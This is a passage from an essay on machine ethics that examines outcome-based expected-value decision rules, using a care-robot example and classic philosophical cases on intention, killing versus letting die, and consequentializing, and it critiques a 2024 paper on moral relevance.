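# Outcome-based decision rules and moral relevance in machine ethics

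## Outcome-based decision rules and the features they ignore

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines that behave acceptably when no person is making the decision for them. Examples include a car that must swerve one way or the other and a hospital robot with two patients calling at once. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe the field's task as the search for constraints on behaviour that engineers can implement.

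Any such machine needs a decision rule, meaning a procedure by which it picks one option from those open to it. One large family of rules looks only at outcomes. An outcome, here, is the state of the world that follows an act, described without the agent's reasons for acting. (Usage varies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* counts the act itself among its overall consequences, which lets a good deal more in.)

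These rules rest on consequentialism, the moral theory that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who measured consequences in pleasure and pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry breaks this classic theory into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. So a person can reject the claim that only pleasure is good, or the claim that the total matters more than the average, and still be a consequentialist.

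### The rule as a formula

Let A be the set of acts open to the machine. For each act a and each possible outcome o, let P(o | a) be the probability that o follows if the machine does a, and let V(o) be a number for how good o is. The pure outcome-based rule is then:

Choose the act a in A for which EV(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o) is greatest.

An agent following this rule multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the act with the highest total. Baum and colleagues write the same rule as the solution to a Markov decision problem, a standard model in which each act leads from one state of the world to others with known probabilities. They use U, for "utility", in place of V.

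The sum in this formula runs over possible outcomes, not people. If an outcome affects forty patients, any adding up of their gains and losses happens inside V. A designer could also define V differently, for example by giving extra weight to whoever is worst off.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a care robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. A patient can call the robot, but the call does not indicate how urgent the need is, since patients would otherwise be tempted to exaggerate. The robot therefore has only probabilities for whether the patient needs a glass of water or resuscitation. It can either answer the call or recharge its battery.

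The figures in this example are invented. The robot's battery is so low that answering a call will leave it stranded afterwards, which counts as a loss of 15. A resuscitation is worth 100 and a glass of water 2. One call in ten is an emergency.

| Option | Emergency (probability 0.1) | Water (probability 0.9) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 100 − 15 = 85 | 2 − 15 = −13 | 8.5 − 11.7 = −3.2 |
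| Recharge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recharging scores zero in both columns because only the gap between the two options in each column affects the choice. The rule picks recharging. If one call in five were an emergency, answering would score 17 − 10.4 = 6.6, and the rule would pick answering instead. It switches when the probability of an emergency passes about 0.13.

The table does not include why the robot goes to the room, whether it has told this patient it would come, or whose robot it is. Such facts affect the calculation only if they change a probability or a value. Two acts with the same probabilities of the same outcomes therefore get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. The main argument against the rule starts from this result.

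### Why designers like it

V puts a life, a drink and a flat battery on one scale, so the machine can compare any outcomes. It then only has to find the maximum, for which computer science has well-developed methods. The rule always returns an option from a finite list, because at least one option has the highest score. If several share that score, any of them will do.

Lists of rules do less well in this respect. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, note that rules can conflict and that every exception makes a rule longer. They also list problems for the outcome-based approach: deciding which consequences to count and what "utility" measures, and the large amount of computation needed to calculate it. But these are problems in filling in P and V, and once a designer has done that, the procedure does not stall. Baum and colleagues add that a designer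 can support a particular decision, or effectively force it, by adjusting the utilities. In their example, setting the reward for a rescue above the penalty for an empty battery makes human lives count for more than keeping the robot running.

The pure rule combines two commitments, looking only at outcomes and maximising a single quantity, and each can occur without the other. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes a framework in which an agent acts to make the world more compatible with its values. The agent has several values, which do not reduce to one another, and each sets a threshold that a state of affairs has to meet. The paper's term for this is "satisficing", meaning that a good enough outcome suffices. Conversely, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing about AI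 safety, reports the argument that a utility function can also implement theories much like duty-based ethics, so maximising something does not by itself make a machine consequentialist.

### What people had built by 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases and followed up related work until they had 49 papers describing 48 machines. They included only systems that were explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations and described in enough detail to implement. Two philosophers and a computer scientist then sorted the papers by the type of moral theory their machines used.

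| Type of theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontological (rules and duties) | 15 |
| Hybrid | 12 |
| Consequentialist | 9 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |
| Configurable by the user | 4 |
| Particularist (case by case, no general principles) | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |

There are 50 entries because one 2004 paper describes two machines of different types, "Jeremy" and "W.D.", and appears under both. Nearly all the consequentialist systems were act-utilitarian, meaning that they judged each act separately by whether it had the best consequences, as the formula above does.

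The pure outcome-based rule was therefore never the default in this literature, but its influence was wider than its nine entries suggest. Six of the twelve hybrids put rules first and consequences second. The survey illustrates this design with a machine that follows its rules until they conflict and then maximises utility. The survey is now dated, since the newest systems in its classification are from 2018, before large language models, and most were top-down designs in which a person had written in the moral theory.

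Tolmeijer and colleagues also compare the inputs each type of system takes. A consequentialist system takes the consequences of an action, while a deontological system also takes the agent's mental states. Their example is John, who means to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed himself and so tells her the truth. A Kantian would call John's action wrong, even though Sally arrives by the best route.

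### Five distinctions

Arguments about cases like John's go wrong quickly unless a few things stay apart.

A standard of rightness determines which acts are right, while a decision rule is the procedure an agent uses to choose. Most consequentialists offer their principle as a standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denying that people should consult it before every act. Similarly, physics governs the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate. A consequentialist engineer might therefore have good reason to keep the formula out of a machine, for instance because the machine would estimate the probabilities badly. An engineer who rejects consequentialism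 might still use the formula to schedule battery charging. An objection to the formula as a procedure is not by itself an objection to consequentialism, or vice versa.

Actual outcomes can differ from expected ones. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences determine whether an act is right, but not if expected consequences do, since the crash was very improbable when she bought the ticket. The formula above uses expected value, and a machine could hardly do otherwise, because it has only its probabilities when it chooses.

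Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly but say nobody should blame her, because her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the crash. This reply relies on the difference between permissibility, which concerns whether an act may be done, and blame, which concerns what to think of the agent who did it. Someone can also deserve blame for a permissible act if they did it for a contemptible reason.

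That brings in the agent's mental states, including motive and intention, which are distinct. A motive is what moves an agent to act, such as greed or concern. An intention is what the agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to one. Two nurses may both intend to relieve a patient's pain, one out of kindness and the other out of a desire for promotion. A result that the agent foresees but does not aim at is a side effect. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Carol knows that the meat is rotten but feeds it to her children because she does not want to buy more. She hopes it will not make them sick, but it does. Their sickness is foreseeable, though Carol did not intend it.

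John Stuart Mill insisted on this separation. A critic had raised the case of a tyrant who saves his enemy from drowning to torture him. Mill replied that the morality of the act depends on the intention, "what the agent wills to do", and that the rescue was only the first step of something far worse than letting the man drown. The motive is the feeling that makes the agent will the act. Mill held that when the motive makes no difference to the act, it makes no difference to the act's morality, though it matters a great deal to our estimate of the agent. Ridge (2002), in *Mill's Intentions and Motives*, finds this puzzling at first sight, since one would expect a utilitarian to treat motives and intentions alike when either may influence the consequences.

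The last distinction, between agent-neutral and agent-relative, concerns reasons and values. Suppose you have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry, following Thomas Nagel, shows that this reason can take two forms. If the reason is that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and phoning a stranger would do just as well. If the reason is that the call would make *your friend* happy, it is agent-relative because it refers back to you. Promises and duties to one's own children are the usual examples of agent-relative reasons.

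Consequentialists disagree about whether there is one ranking of outcomes for everybody or potentially a different ranking for each agent, as PhilPapers' *varieties of consequentialism* page puts it. The formula would use a single V for the first view and a V with a subscript for the agent for the second. A hospital could install the same V in every robot, or it could have each robot give extra weight to the patients assigned to it, in which case two robots could rank the same outcome differently without either having made an error.

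### Two senses of "moral relevance"

The phrase "morally relevant" turns up throughout this debate with two meanings.

"Relevance" sometimes applies to a *feature*, a fact about an act or an agent that can change the moral verdict on the act. Intention is relevant in this sense if what the agent aimed at could change an act from permissible to wrong, or from wrong to permissible. The title of *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* uses "relevance" this way, and "deontic" means to do with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

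Elsewhere, "relevant" describes a person's claim to be helped or spared when it is strong enough to count against a competing claim. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon speaks of a relation of relevance between harms. On such a view, a broken leg might count against a death, while a mild headache does not, however many people have headaches.

*Moral Relevance Approach for AI Ethics* (2024), an article from the School of Philosophy at Shanxi University, uses both meanings without signaling the change. It proposes that a machine should check for moral relevance before it applies the utilitarian principle. It introduces this check with a case about claims, in which an autonomous vehicle can either save its driver or prevent a short, trivial power cut that would affect thousands of people. The article holds that the vehicle should save the driver because the power cut is not relevant in the way that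 a death is. Its reasons for the check, however, are about features. It argues that consequentialism cannot tell killing someone from letting someone die, because both have the same expected outcome and the difference lies in the agent's motivations and intentions.

These two checks address different problems. Discarding weak claims doesn't help distinguish killing from letting die, because both cases involve a claim to life, which is too strong to discard. Testing intentions doesn't help with the power cut, because the machine may have the same aims whichever option it chooses, and the difficulty is whether thousands of small inconveniences can add up to a death. The checks also need different inputs, the first a measure of how much each person stands to lose and the second an account of the machine's aims. A designer who installs "a relevance check" has to know which of the two it is.

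## The argument from identical outcomes

Critics of the pure outcome-based rule argue that some of its ties must be mistakes:

1. The rule scores an act only by the values and probabilities of its possible outcomes.
2. So two acts with the same possible outcomes, equally probable, get the same score. If the alternatives open to the two agents match as well, the rule permits both acts or forbids both.
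3. In some pairs that match in all these respects, one act is permissible and the other is not.
4. So the rule gets at least one act wrong in every such pair, however the designer defines V over outcomes.

Step 2 mentions alternatives because, under a maximising rule, whether an act is right depends on how its outcome compares with those of the alternatives. Suppose a lifeguard on each of two beaches saves one swimmer while two others drown. If the first lifeguard could have reached all three swimmers and the second could have reached only one, then under the rule the first acted wrongly and the second did not. The verdicts differ even though the outcomes are the same, but this is no objection to the rule.

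The argument's success depends on step 3, since the other steps follow from how the rule works. One sound pair of acts is enough to establish it. A defender of the rule can reject a proposed pair by showing that the outcomes differ after all, or that the acts differ only in how much blame they deserve. People may also be reacting to what an act reveals about the agent's future conduct, which is a good reason to distrust the agent but doesn't make the act wrong.

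### Two rescuers

Two people each pull a stranger out of a river, one because she is worried about the stranger and the other because he wants the reward. Suppose both get the reward, so the outcomes match.

Hardly anyone thinks the second rescuer should have stayed on the bank. Both acts are permissible, so this pair doesn't support step 3. We judge the rescuers differently, and perhaps expect different things of them, since the second may walk past a drowning man who looks poor. Mill says in the footnote to *Utilitarianism* that separates motive from intention that a motive matters to our estimate of the agent, especially if it indicates a settled disposition from which useful or hurtful acts are likely to follow.

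In an example Mill took from the Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies, a tyrant saves a man from drowning in order to torture him. The tyrant acts as a kind rescuer would until they reach the bank, but then the man is taken to be tortured instead of going home. An outcome-based rule can condemn this rescue as long as it assigns a high probability to the torture. The tyrant's intention matters to the calculation as evidence for that probability.

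Mill's footnote also includes a second example from Davies, which Mill does not discuss. A man betrays a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend. Davies asked whether a utilitarian must call this a crime, as if the man had done it from the meanest motive. Here too the outcomes differ, because this betrayal, unlike an ordinary one, saves a life.

Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn't* describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but not for the reasons morality demands it. It would be strange to tell him that his motive means he should not spare the man.

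### Two bombers

Bombing cases look more promising because one of the agents aims at harm. In Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991), a country called Bad has invaded a country called Good. In one case, a Good pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill children in a hospital next door. In the other, he bombs a children's hospital to terrorize the Bads into suing for peace. Many people think that only the first raid is permissible.

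The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. Roughly, it allows an agent to cause harm in pursuit of a good end if the good is proportionate to the harm and the agent does not intend the harm as a means. The first pilot foresees the children's deaths, but only the second pilot's plan depends on them.

In this version the outcomes differ, because the factory survives only one of the raids. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes a version by the philosopher Michael Bratman in which the outcomes match more closely. Both of his bombers know that the children will die, and both missions weaken the enemy equally. Bratman adds that a person can accept the difference between intending a means and expecting a side effect without giving it so much moral weight.

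Thomson removes the remaining mismatch by imagining a single raid. A pilot ordered to bomb a town with a factory and a children's hospital asks whether he may. If intention settles the matter, the right answer is yes if he would be aiming at the factory and no if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson finds this very odd advice. She doubts that anyone can think the pilot should decide by "looking inward" for the intention with which he would drop the bombs.

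Thomson concludes that intention is irrelevant to whether a person may do something, and supports this with the case of Alfred, whose wife is dying and who wants her to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may surely give it to her, because she needs it to live. He would be gravely at fault for doing so, but in her view fault is separate from permissibility, and intention matters morally only because it bears on fault.

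Alfred's case is a poor guide for a machine, though, because he has a false belief as well as a bad intention, and the expected-value formula uses the agent's beliefs. A robot nurse that was nearly certain the bottle held poison would give "administer it" a very low score whatever its intention. To isolate intention, we need two agents with the same beliefs.

Scanlon recounts another of Thomson's cases in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, a published exchange with Dancy. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but will also kill him. One doctor intends to end the pain by ending the patient's life. Another intends to relieve the pain with the drug, knowing that it will kill him. Thomson thinks it absurd that the second doctor may give the drug and the first may not. She also thinks the patient should not have to wait for the next shift because the doctor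 on duty dislikes him.

One reply is to divide the act more finely, so that Alfred may give his wife the bottle but may not give-it-to-her-to-kill-her. Thomson accepts that this could be true, though odd to say, but insists that he may give her the bottle whatever else we say. The finer division also causes trouble for a machine whose list of options includes "drop the bombs" only once, because no ranking of that list can permit dropping them for one purpose and forbid it for another.

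A better reply is that advice sometimes does require a person to consider his own intentions. Suppose a man asks whether he may tell a lender, "I'll pay you back on Friday." A natural answer is that he may if he intends to pay. So the oddness of the advice to the pilot does not show that intention never matters, though it may still be irrelevant to bombing.

Defenders of double effect also try to explain why aiming at harm should differ morally from causing it as a side effect. According to *Intention Character and Double Effect*, an agent both causes and seeks an intended effect, but only causes a side effect. This describes the difference well, but a critic will ask why it should affect what the pilot may do, and not just what we think of him. In support of intention's relevance, McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, points to many moral beliefs that have been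 fairly stable across times and cultures and seem to presuppose that intention can affect permissibility. Anyone who rejects that idea has to explain those beliefs in some other way or give them up.

It isn't clear that the two bombers deserve different amounts of blame, and Scanlon cites Jonathan Bennett as doubting it. Both pilots want to win the war and are willing to kill children to do it, so it is hard to see why intending the deaths as a means should be worse than accepting them as a side effect. The pilots do differ in their likely conduct. If the children leave the town the night before the raid, the pilot who accepted their deaths as a side effect flies anyway and is relieved, while the pilot who intended them has lost his target and may go looking for the children. A commander therefore has good reason to care which pilot she has, even if the raid is equally permissible for both.

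### Scanlon's alternative to intention

If intention doesn't make terror bombing wrong, something else must. Scanlon's answer starts from two uses of a moral principle. Before acting, an agent can use it to identify the facts that count decisively for or against the act. Afterwards, other people can use it to criticise how the agent reasoned.

Suppose a man could easily save a rival from death but lets him die to have less competition. Looking back, we say he was wrong to treat his own advantage as a good enough reason. But when he was deciding, walking away was wrong because the rival needed help and the advantage didn't count against helping. Scanlon thinks people who appeal to intention mistake the flaw in the agent's reasoning for what makes the act wrong.

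He treats the bombers the same way. His rough statement of the rules of war permits deadly force only when a military objective justifies it, the attackers take care to limit civilian casualties, and the expected casualties are proportionate to the objective. Destroying a factory is such an objective, but killing civilians is not, even if it would shorten the war. A raid that destroys a factory and also demoralises the population is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the factory alone. The pilot can check all of this by looking at the target, without examining his own intentions.

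In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) develops this into a general account that distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning, which depends on the agent's reasons and bears on blame. According to Grover's review, Scanlon claims that permissibility rarely depends on the agent's reasons. In a doctoral dissertation, Markoč (2016) defends the stronger view that intentions are never in themselves a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden. Wołk describes Scanlon's target as an absolutist version of double effect in which permissibility depends solely on intention. But the doctrine as Thomson states it also has a test of proportion, and showing that permissibility doesn't depend solely on intention would not show that it doesn't depend partly on intention.

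The word "rarely" leaves room for cases like one of Scanlon's, in which a woman tells a close friend about her plans to run for office, and the friend doesn't mention that she intends to run for the same post herself. A friend with no such plan could listen and say the same things without doing anything wrong. In a similar case, a man tells his troubles to a friend who is secretly planning to turn them into a comic novel. Scanlon thinks the man may have a complaint even if the novel never appears.

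These differences in permissibility are real, and they depend on what the listener intends. But Scanlon holds that the intention matters only derivatively, because the wrong is letting someone go on confiding on a false assumption. The expected outcomes also aren't quite the same, since a person who intends to write the novel is more likely to write it.

However, the outcome-based rule fails even if intention is morally irrelevant. In two of Scanlon's hospital cases, one patient is in Room A and five are in Room B.

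| | Give the one patient the medicine | Withhold it from him |
|---|---|---|
| *Drug Shortage*: the five need the same medicine, and there is enough for them or for him | One lives, five die | One dies, five live |
| *Drug/Transplant*: the five need organs, which his death would supply | One lives, five die | One dies, five live |

Each option saves the same number of lives in one case as in the other, and in both the hospital would let the patient die by withholding a drug. Yet Scanlon reports that everyone agrees it is permissible to withhold the medicine in *Drug Shortage*, and that everyone he discussed *Drug/Transplant* with agreed it is impermissible there. This evidence is informal, but the verdicts are easy to agree with.

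This pair is much better for step 3 than the pair of bombers. A defender of the rule might say that the outcomes differ because patients would stop trusting a hospital that let people die for their organs. Scanlon therefore gives a version without a hospital. A driver hears on his radio that a car carrying medicine to a sick person has stalled on a lonely road. He could easily help, but if the person dies soon, their organs will save five others. It still seems wrong for him to drive on, and it is hard to see how his decision would damage anyone's trust in medicine.

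The natural explanation is that the driver would intend the death. Scanlon's explanation is that other people's need for the same help can excuse us from helping someone, but the usefulness of that person's body cannot. Otherwise our bodies would be resources on which everyone had an equal claim. He admits he has no full defence of this. The argument against the rule doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because the verdicts differ while the number of deaths stays the same either way.

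Thomson, who thinks intention is irrelevant, also supplies a case of this kind. A runaway trolley is about to kill you, and you could turn it onto a bystander. One person dies either way, so a rule that values lives equally ranks the two options the same. Thomson thinks it is clear that you may not turn the trolley, because the bystander has a right that you not kill him, even though you would not be using his death for anything. The outcomes are equally good but not identical, since a different person dies. A consequentialist might try to include that difference, or the use of someone's body, in a richer description of the outcome.

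### A parent and a stranger

Suppose a child drowns in a pond while an adult watches. In one case the adult is the child's parent, and in the other a stranger. The child dies in both cases, and in both the adult could have saved the child by wading in.

Both adults acted wrongly, so their conduct doesn't differ in permissibility, yet the parent's seems worse. That may partly be a reaction to what it reveals, since a parent who can watch this happen is probably a danger to the child's siblings. But most people would also say that the parent owed the child more than the stranger did.

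That extra duty affects permissibility only when the rescue puts a heavy burden on the rescuer. If the pond were a flooded river, where a rescuer would run a serious risk of drowning, many people would say that the stranger may stay on the bank but the parent may not. *Deontology*, a survey chapter on theories of duty, gives the two parts of this view separate names. An *option* is a permission to stop helping once the burden exceeds what duty demands, and on this view the stranger has one but the parent does not. A *duty of special relationship* is one that a person owes only to people with a particular relation to them, such as their children.

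The outcomes are the same if we assume that the two adults face the same risk and that their deaths would be equally bad. Both adults may also act out of fear and aim to stay alive. So a machine that could test intentions perfectly would still fail to detect the difference, which is each adult's relationship to the child.

Klement's *Agency, Character and The Real Failure of Consequentialism* reports a related case without risk, from Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton, in which a person can save either their own child or two children they don't know. It seems that a parent may save their own child, and perhaps must. If a stranger saved that same child and left the other two, the outcome would be the same, with one child alive and two dead, but the stranger's choice would be much harder to justify.

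Consequentialists can reply that the parent acts wrongly in saving one child instead of two, but that nobody should blame them for it. The world goes better when parents are disposed to put their own children first, and the parent acted on that disposition. On this view, the difference is in blame, not permissibility. Klement sets out this reply before rejecting consequentialism for other reasons. The reply is harder to accept here than in the case of the two rescuers, because it implies that the parent should have let their own child drown.

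### Smith and Jones

The most famous matched pair in this debate was meant to show that the distinction between killing and letting die does not matter. Rachels (1975) presented it in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, a *New England Journal of Medicine* article against the view that doctors may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and sneaks into the bathroom with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

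The two cases match very closely. Each boy drowns, and each would have lived if the man had chosen differently. Both men have the same motive and the same goal. They would probably behave the same way in future, since Jones was prepared to do exactly what Smith did. Rachels thinks neither man behaved better. If letting die were in itself less bad than killing, Jones could defend himself by saying that he only stood there, and Rachels calls such a defence a "grotesque perversion of moral reasoning".

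If Rachels is right, the outcome-based rule handles this pair correctly. But he asks which man was more reprehensible and whether each was a bad man, which are mostly questions about blame. We can't learn much about permissibility from this pair, because both acts are so plainly wrong that any extra wrongness in killing wouldn't change the verdict.

Rachels also explains why killing seems worse in general. Most of the killings people hear about are murders for gain or the like, while most of the cases of letting die that they hear about involve doctors acting humanely. Motive and method usually vary together, and his examples pull them apart:

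| | Killing | Letting die |
|---|---|---|
| For personal gain | Smith | Jones |
| Out of compassion | Doctor gives a lethal injection | Doctor withholds treatment |

Rachels sees a moral difference between the rows but none between the columns in themselves. The two doctors' actions may still have different consequences. In his example, a patient with incurable throat cancer is in unbearable pain and will die within days. If the doctor merely stops treatment, the patient may take longer to die and suffer more than if the doctor gives a lethal injection. The two doctors therefore don't produce the same outcome, and an outcome-based rule that counted pain would favour the injection.

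The philosopher Shelly Kagan warned against inferences like the one from Smith and Jones to the claim that killing is *never* worse than letting die. Such inferences assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to an act's moral status, so that a feature that makes no difference in one well-matched pair of cases makes none in any other. But features may interact, so the same feature could make a difference in another case.

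Suppose, as a toy example, that the wrongness of an act is the larger of two numbers, m and k. Let m be 1 if the agent acts from malice and 0 otherwise, and let k be 1 if the agent kills and 0 if the agent lets someone die. Smith and Jones both act from malice, so both score 1, and killing seems to make no difference. Without malice, though, an agent who kills scores 1 and an agent who lets someone die scores 0. A researcher who looked only at Smith and Jones would wrongly conclude that k is irrelevant.

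Promises are a more realistic example. The chapter on deontology criticises W. D. Ross, a philosopher who listed several basic duties, for assuming that whatever is fundamentally relevant in one case is relevant in the same way in every case. A promise usually gives someone a reason to keep it, but not if it was extracted by force or is a promise to carry out a contract killing. The chapter also gives Jonathan Dancy's example of children's games in which lying is part of the fun and so doesn't count against playing.

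Kagan's warning applies to critics of the outcome-based rule as well as to Rachels. Step 3 needs only one pair in which some feature changes the verdict. But if a designer then subtracts a fixed penalty from V wherever that feature appears, they are assuming that it matters equally everywhere. *Drug/Transplant* may show that a doctor must not let a patient die for his organs, but we can't infer from it how much to subtract, or whether to subtract anything, when the patient has asked to die.

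### The argument in the 2024 paper

*Moral Relevance Approach for AI Ethics* bases its version of the argument on the difference between killing and letting die. It attributes this difference to the agents' different motivations and intentions, an explanation it credits to the moral philosopher Frances Kamm.

Rachels's pair is a problem for that explanation. Smith kills and Jones lets die, but they have the same motive and the same end. If motive and intention separated killing from letting die, there would be no difference between what Smith and Jones did. The compassionate doctors also share a motive, though a good one, since each wants to spare the patient further pain. A person can kill or let die with almost any motive, so motive can't distinguish the two.

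The paper's next sentence gives a different explanation. A killer initiates an interference with the victim, while someone who lets a person die fails to act against a danger. This distinguishes Smith from Jones by what each causes, but the paper obscures that difference by adding that the killer interferes *intentionally*. The two explanations would lead an engineer to build different machines, because a machine can check its own motives without checking whether it started the chain of events that led to a death.

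The argument also has some smaller errors. The example assumes that killing and letting die have the same consequences, which is often false, as the patient with throat cancer shows. The paper also concludes that an AI "cannot make moral judgments" if it relies on consequences alone, but the outcome-based rule does return a judgment on each act. The objection should be that these judgments are sometimes wrong. Finally, the argument begins with the motives of the agent who kills or lets die, but the conclusion refers to the motives and reasons of the agents "who are influenced", which seems to mean the people affected.

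Reviewer 3 noticed the weak spot in *Moral Relevance Approach for AI Ethics*. In the review reports, which the publisher put online, the reviewer quotes the sentence about Kamm and finds it unpersuasive because the paper does not analyse the case in enough depth. The reviewer does not say what is missing or mention Rachels. Reviewer 2 asked what the same example had to do with AI.

The author agreed with both reviewers and referred them to the same short addition. In it, the author writes that the example illustrates how an AI relying only on consequences would fail, since acts with the same consequence can be morally evaluated differently because of the agents' motivations and intentions. This answers Reviewer 2 but only restates the claim that Reviewer 3 had questioned, and the published paper still contains the sentence about Kamm.

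## Two consequentialist replies: richer outcomes and indirect rules

Consequentialists have two main replies to the argument from identical outcomes. The first is that the outcomes in the matched pairs only look identical, because a full description of each would include whatever makes the moral difference. The second is that a machine should obey constraints, but only because obeying them leads to better results.

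### Building the feature into the outcome

In Scanlon's *Drug Shortage* and *Drug/Transplant*, withholding the medicine leads to one death and five survivors. But the hospital lets a patient die for his organs only in *Drug/Transplant*. If V gives a low enough value to any outcome that includes such an event, the rule will permit withholding the medicine in the first case and forbid it in the second.

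Philosophers call this move "consequentializing". Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to find the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant and count them among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

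The recipe needs a broad notion of outcome. Utilitarians usually count only what an act causes, since they care only about pleasure and pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry, it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. On this reading, two acts that differ in a relevant feature never have the same outcome, so the critic can't find a pair for step 3.

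The consequentializer keeps the formula but accepts the critic's claim that a rule based only on the state of the world after the act gets some cases wrong. They still disagree about whether ranking richer outcomes is enough to get those cases right.

### Killing one to prevent two killings

Suppose V counts every killing as −1, whoever commits it. An agent learns that two other people will each commit a murder unless she kills an innocent person herself. Killing scores −1 and refusing scores −2, so the rule requires her to kill. Robert Nozick called a theory of this type a "utilitarianism of rights", since it minimises violations of rights as utilitarianism maximises happiness. Most people who believe in a right not to be killed think it forbids this killing, even though refusing would lead to more violations.

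The usual remedy is to give each agent her own ranking of outcomes. Suppose an agent can prevent two killings by other people by killing one person herself. If her own killings count −3 each and other people's count −1, killing scores −3 and refusing scores −2, so she should refuse.

The same problem arises if she would commit all the killings herself. Suppose she knows that unless she kills one person today, she will give in to a threat tomorrow and kill two. Killing today scores −3 and refusing scores −6, so the rule again requires her to kill. If the constraint forbids killing one person to prevent two killings, it is hard to see why it should stop applying just because she would commit all of them. The ranking must also depend on when she acts if the rule is to forbid killing today.

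| How V counts killings | Kill one, or let two others kill one each | Kill one today, or kill two tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Every killing −1 | −1 against −2: kill | −1 against −2: kill |
| The agent's own −3, other people's −1 | −3 against −2: refuse | −3 against −6: kill |
| The agent's own today −3, all others −1 | −3 against −2: refuse | −3 against −2: refuse |

The last row gives the verdicts that a defender of the constraint wants, but the ranking changes between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, a course of events in which the agent kills two people on Tuesday scores −2, but by Tuesday it scores −6. A designer can program this, but V no longer measures how good the world is in any ordinary sense.

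The figure of 3 is also arbitrary. With that weight, the agent should kill one person to stop four murders, since −3 is better than −4. Someone who thinks the ban is absolute wants no such threshold. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how to recast an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign roughly infinite disvalue to her own lies. She will then never lie to stop other people from lying. But if she must tell one lie now or two later, both options score minus infinity, so they tie and the rule permits the lie now. Dreier's version gives the forbidden act a negative weight with lexical priority, so no other benefit can make up for it. If the rule then counts violations, one lie is better than two, and she *must* lie now.

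The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to accept these rankings that doesn't depend on the verdicts they produce. In its example, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Abe has a special responsibility for what he does himself, so he should prefer keeping his promise even though two broken promises are worse than one. This is a good reason to accept the ranking in the second row of the table, but it doesn't support the one in the third, because the agent is responsible for tomorrow's killings as well as today's.

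The same entry reports an objection from the philosopher Christopher Howard. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks the reason not to kill him is his value as a person, which forbids using him as a mere means. A ranking that puts your own killings last seems to replace this reason with a self-indulgent wish to avoid being a killer yourself. The entry replies that this same value may explain why you ought to prefer not killing him.

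This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Each of tomorrow's two victims has the same value as today's victim, so their value alone can't explain why the agent must spare today's victim. She also needs the idea that respect for a person rules out killing him, even to prevent more disrespect later. That idea settles what she should do, and the ranking merely records the result. W. D. Ross similarly objected that if a broken promise is a bad thing to have happened, it is bad because breaking the promise was wrong.

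### What no single ranking can represent

Brown argues that consequentialism cannot imitate every moral theory, and so rules some out, provided that it keeps the idea of maximising the good. He treats an outcome as a whole possible world, and calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are those whose worlds rank highest. He proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

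*Agent neutrality* requires that any two agents choosing among the same worlds have the same permissible options. A constraint against killing violates this condition. If you and I each choose between a world in which only you kill and a world in which only I kill, then under the constraint each of us may choose only the world in which the other kills.

Brown accepts that agent-relative theories are coherent, but thinks they imply many things to be maximised, one for each agent. Someone might object that two agents both maximise the same thing, "good relative to the agent", as two runners both aim at winning. Brown replies that such a theory never picks out exactly one ranking. Nobody has to choose between being one person in one world and a different person in another, so a ranking can order those options either way without affecting any act.

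*No moral dilemmas* requires that at least one option is always permissible. An absolute ban on violating rights breaks this condition if an agent can ever face a choice in which every option violates some right, because the ban then forbids every option. A ranking of finitely many options avoids this problem because it always has at least one top-ranked option.

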